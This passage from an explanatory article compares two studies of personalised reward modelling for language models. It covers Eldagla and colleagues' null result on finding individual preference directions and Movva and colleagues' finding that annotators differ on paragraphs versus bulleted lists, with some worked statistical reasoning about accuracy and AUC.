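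To check that their method could detect personal differences if they existed, Eldagla and colleagues also tested it on data with known differences. Among simulated users, a person's own direction predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's did. They then altered the real PRISM embeddings so that two groups of people had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, and the method assigned 99 per cent of people to the right group.

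However, the planted preferences were strong. Even the smallest made the two answers differ along the chosen direction by half the typical total distance between answers. In a 4,096-dimensional space, answers typically differ along a random direction by about one sixty-fourth of that distance, so the planted difference was about 30 times larger. Real tastes may concern directions along which answers vary more than that, but the experiment does not show how small a difference the method could detect.

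Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the real data could contain weaker preferences, or preferences that the embedding represents differently. PRISM also has about a tenth as much data per person as Community Alignment. All the embeddings came from one eight-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained to give every answer a single score and so may have discarded some information relevant to people's disagreements.

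They found another reason to be cautious about naming directions. They had two language models write examples of the same six concepts, then used each model's examples to find a direction for each concept in the embedding. The two directions were similar for most concepts, but for repetition they were nearly unrelated and slightly opposed (a cosine of −0.25), even though both sets of examples looked correct.

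### Lists or paragraphs

Movva and colleagues did find a personal difference in Community Alignment, by looking at one feature at a time. Using the features they had learned from the answers, they let a feature's effect vary between annotators:

$$\beta_{j,a}\sim N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_{j,a}$ is the effect of feature $j$ on annotator $a$'s choices, $\beta_j$ is the average effect, and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation of the effect across annotators, so a large $\tau_j$ means that annotators differ widely in how they respond to the feature.

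Annotators differed most on whether an answer should use paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. This feature had a standard deviation of 0.42, and the next largest was 0.22. Most annotators prefer lists, but the model estimates that 18 per cent prefer paragraphs. The second most divisive feature was similar: when someone asks for a draft, some annotators want continuous prose and others want an outline or a template.

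Movva and colleagues then personalised only the first feature. They fitted a general model to the half of annotators who had made the fewest judgements, then used between one and 16 conversations from each of the others to adjust that person's weight on paragraphs. This improved the AUC on the person's remaining conversations by up to 1.1 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain. When they used few conversations, it helped to choose those in which the answers differed most in format.

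Some of this gain may not come from differences between individuals. The general model was trained only on judgements from people who made few of them. If frequent annotators as a group like paragraphs more or less than those people do, adjusting the weights for frequent annotators would help even if they all had the same taste as each other.

Still, the result is compatible with Eldagla and colleagues' finding. Movva and colleagues knew which feature to adjust and estimated one number per person, whereas a model with eight directions has to learn which directions matter and then estimate eight numbers for each person. Each extra number adds error, which can cancel a small benefit.

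The two studies also measure success differently. If a model learns that someone likes paragraphs and lowers its estimate of a list's chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, it still predicts that the list will win, so its accuracy stays the same. But its AUC can improve, because AUC depends on how the model ranks its predictions.

A real difference between people can also have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose that format decides one comparison in ten, and that the 18 per cent of people who like paragraphs choose them over lists in 60 per cent of those comparisons. When format decides, a model that predicts lists for everyone is right 40 per cent of the time for these people, and one that predicts paragraphs for them is right 60 per cent of the time. Even if the second model identifies all of these people correctly, the improvement over all people and comparisons is $0.1\times0.18\times0.2=0.0036$,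 or about a third of a percentage point.

Developers who adjust a single named feature also know what they are changing, so they can personalise the format of answers without adjusting politics or safety. This matters because Dong and colleagues found that some personalisation methods reduced performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent.

### What a null result can say about dimensions

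Eldagla and colleagues' model was about as accurate on Community Alignment with one direction as with 20. The shared average, which even a model with one direction includes, accounted for all of that accuracy. The result therefore has no bearing on how people differ, although accuracy that levels off at one direction would normally suggest that one factor is enough.

The null result is evidence against people in these data differing strongly along a few directions that the embedding represents well, because the method found differences of that kind when they were planted. But the result would look much the same if people hardly differed at all, differed weakly along one axis, or differed a great deal along a very large number of axes.

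To illustrate the last case, suppose that everyone is perfectly consistent, and that shared taste accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the utility gaps between answers and personal taste for the other 20 per cent. If the gaps are normally distributed, a model of shared taste alone predicts 85.2 per cent of choices. If personal taste is spread evenly over 100 unrelated directions, the best eight capture only 8 per cent of it. Adding them raises accuracy to 85.9 per cent if the model knows everyone's eight weights exactly. Estimating those weights from 15 comparisons per person could easily introduce enough error to cancel the gain.
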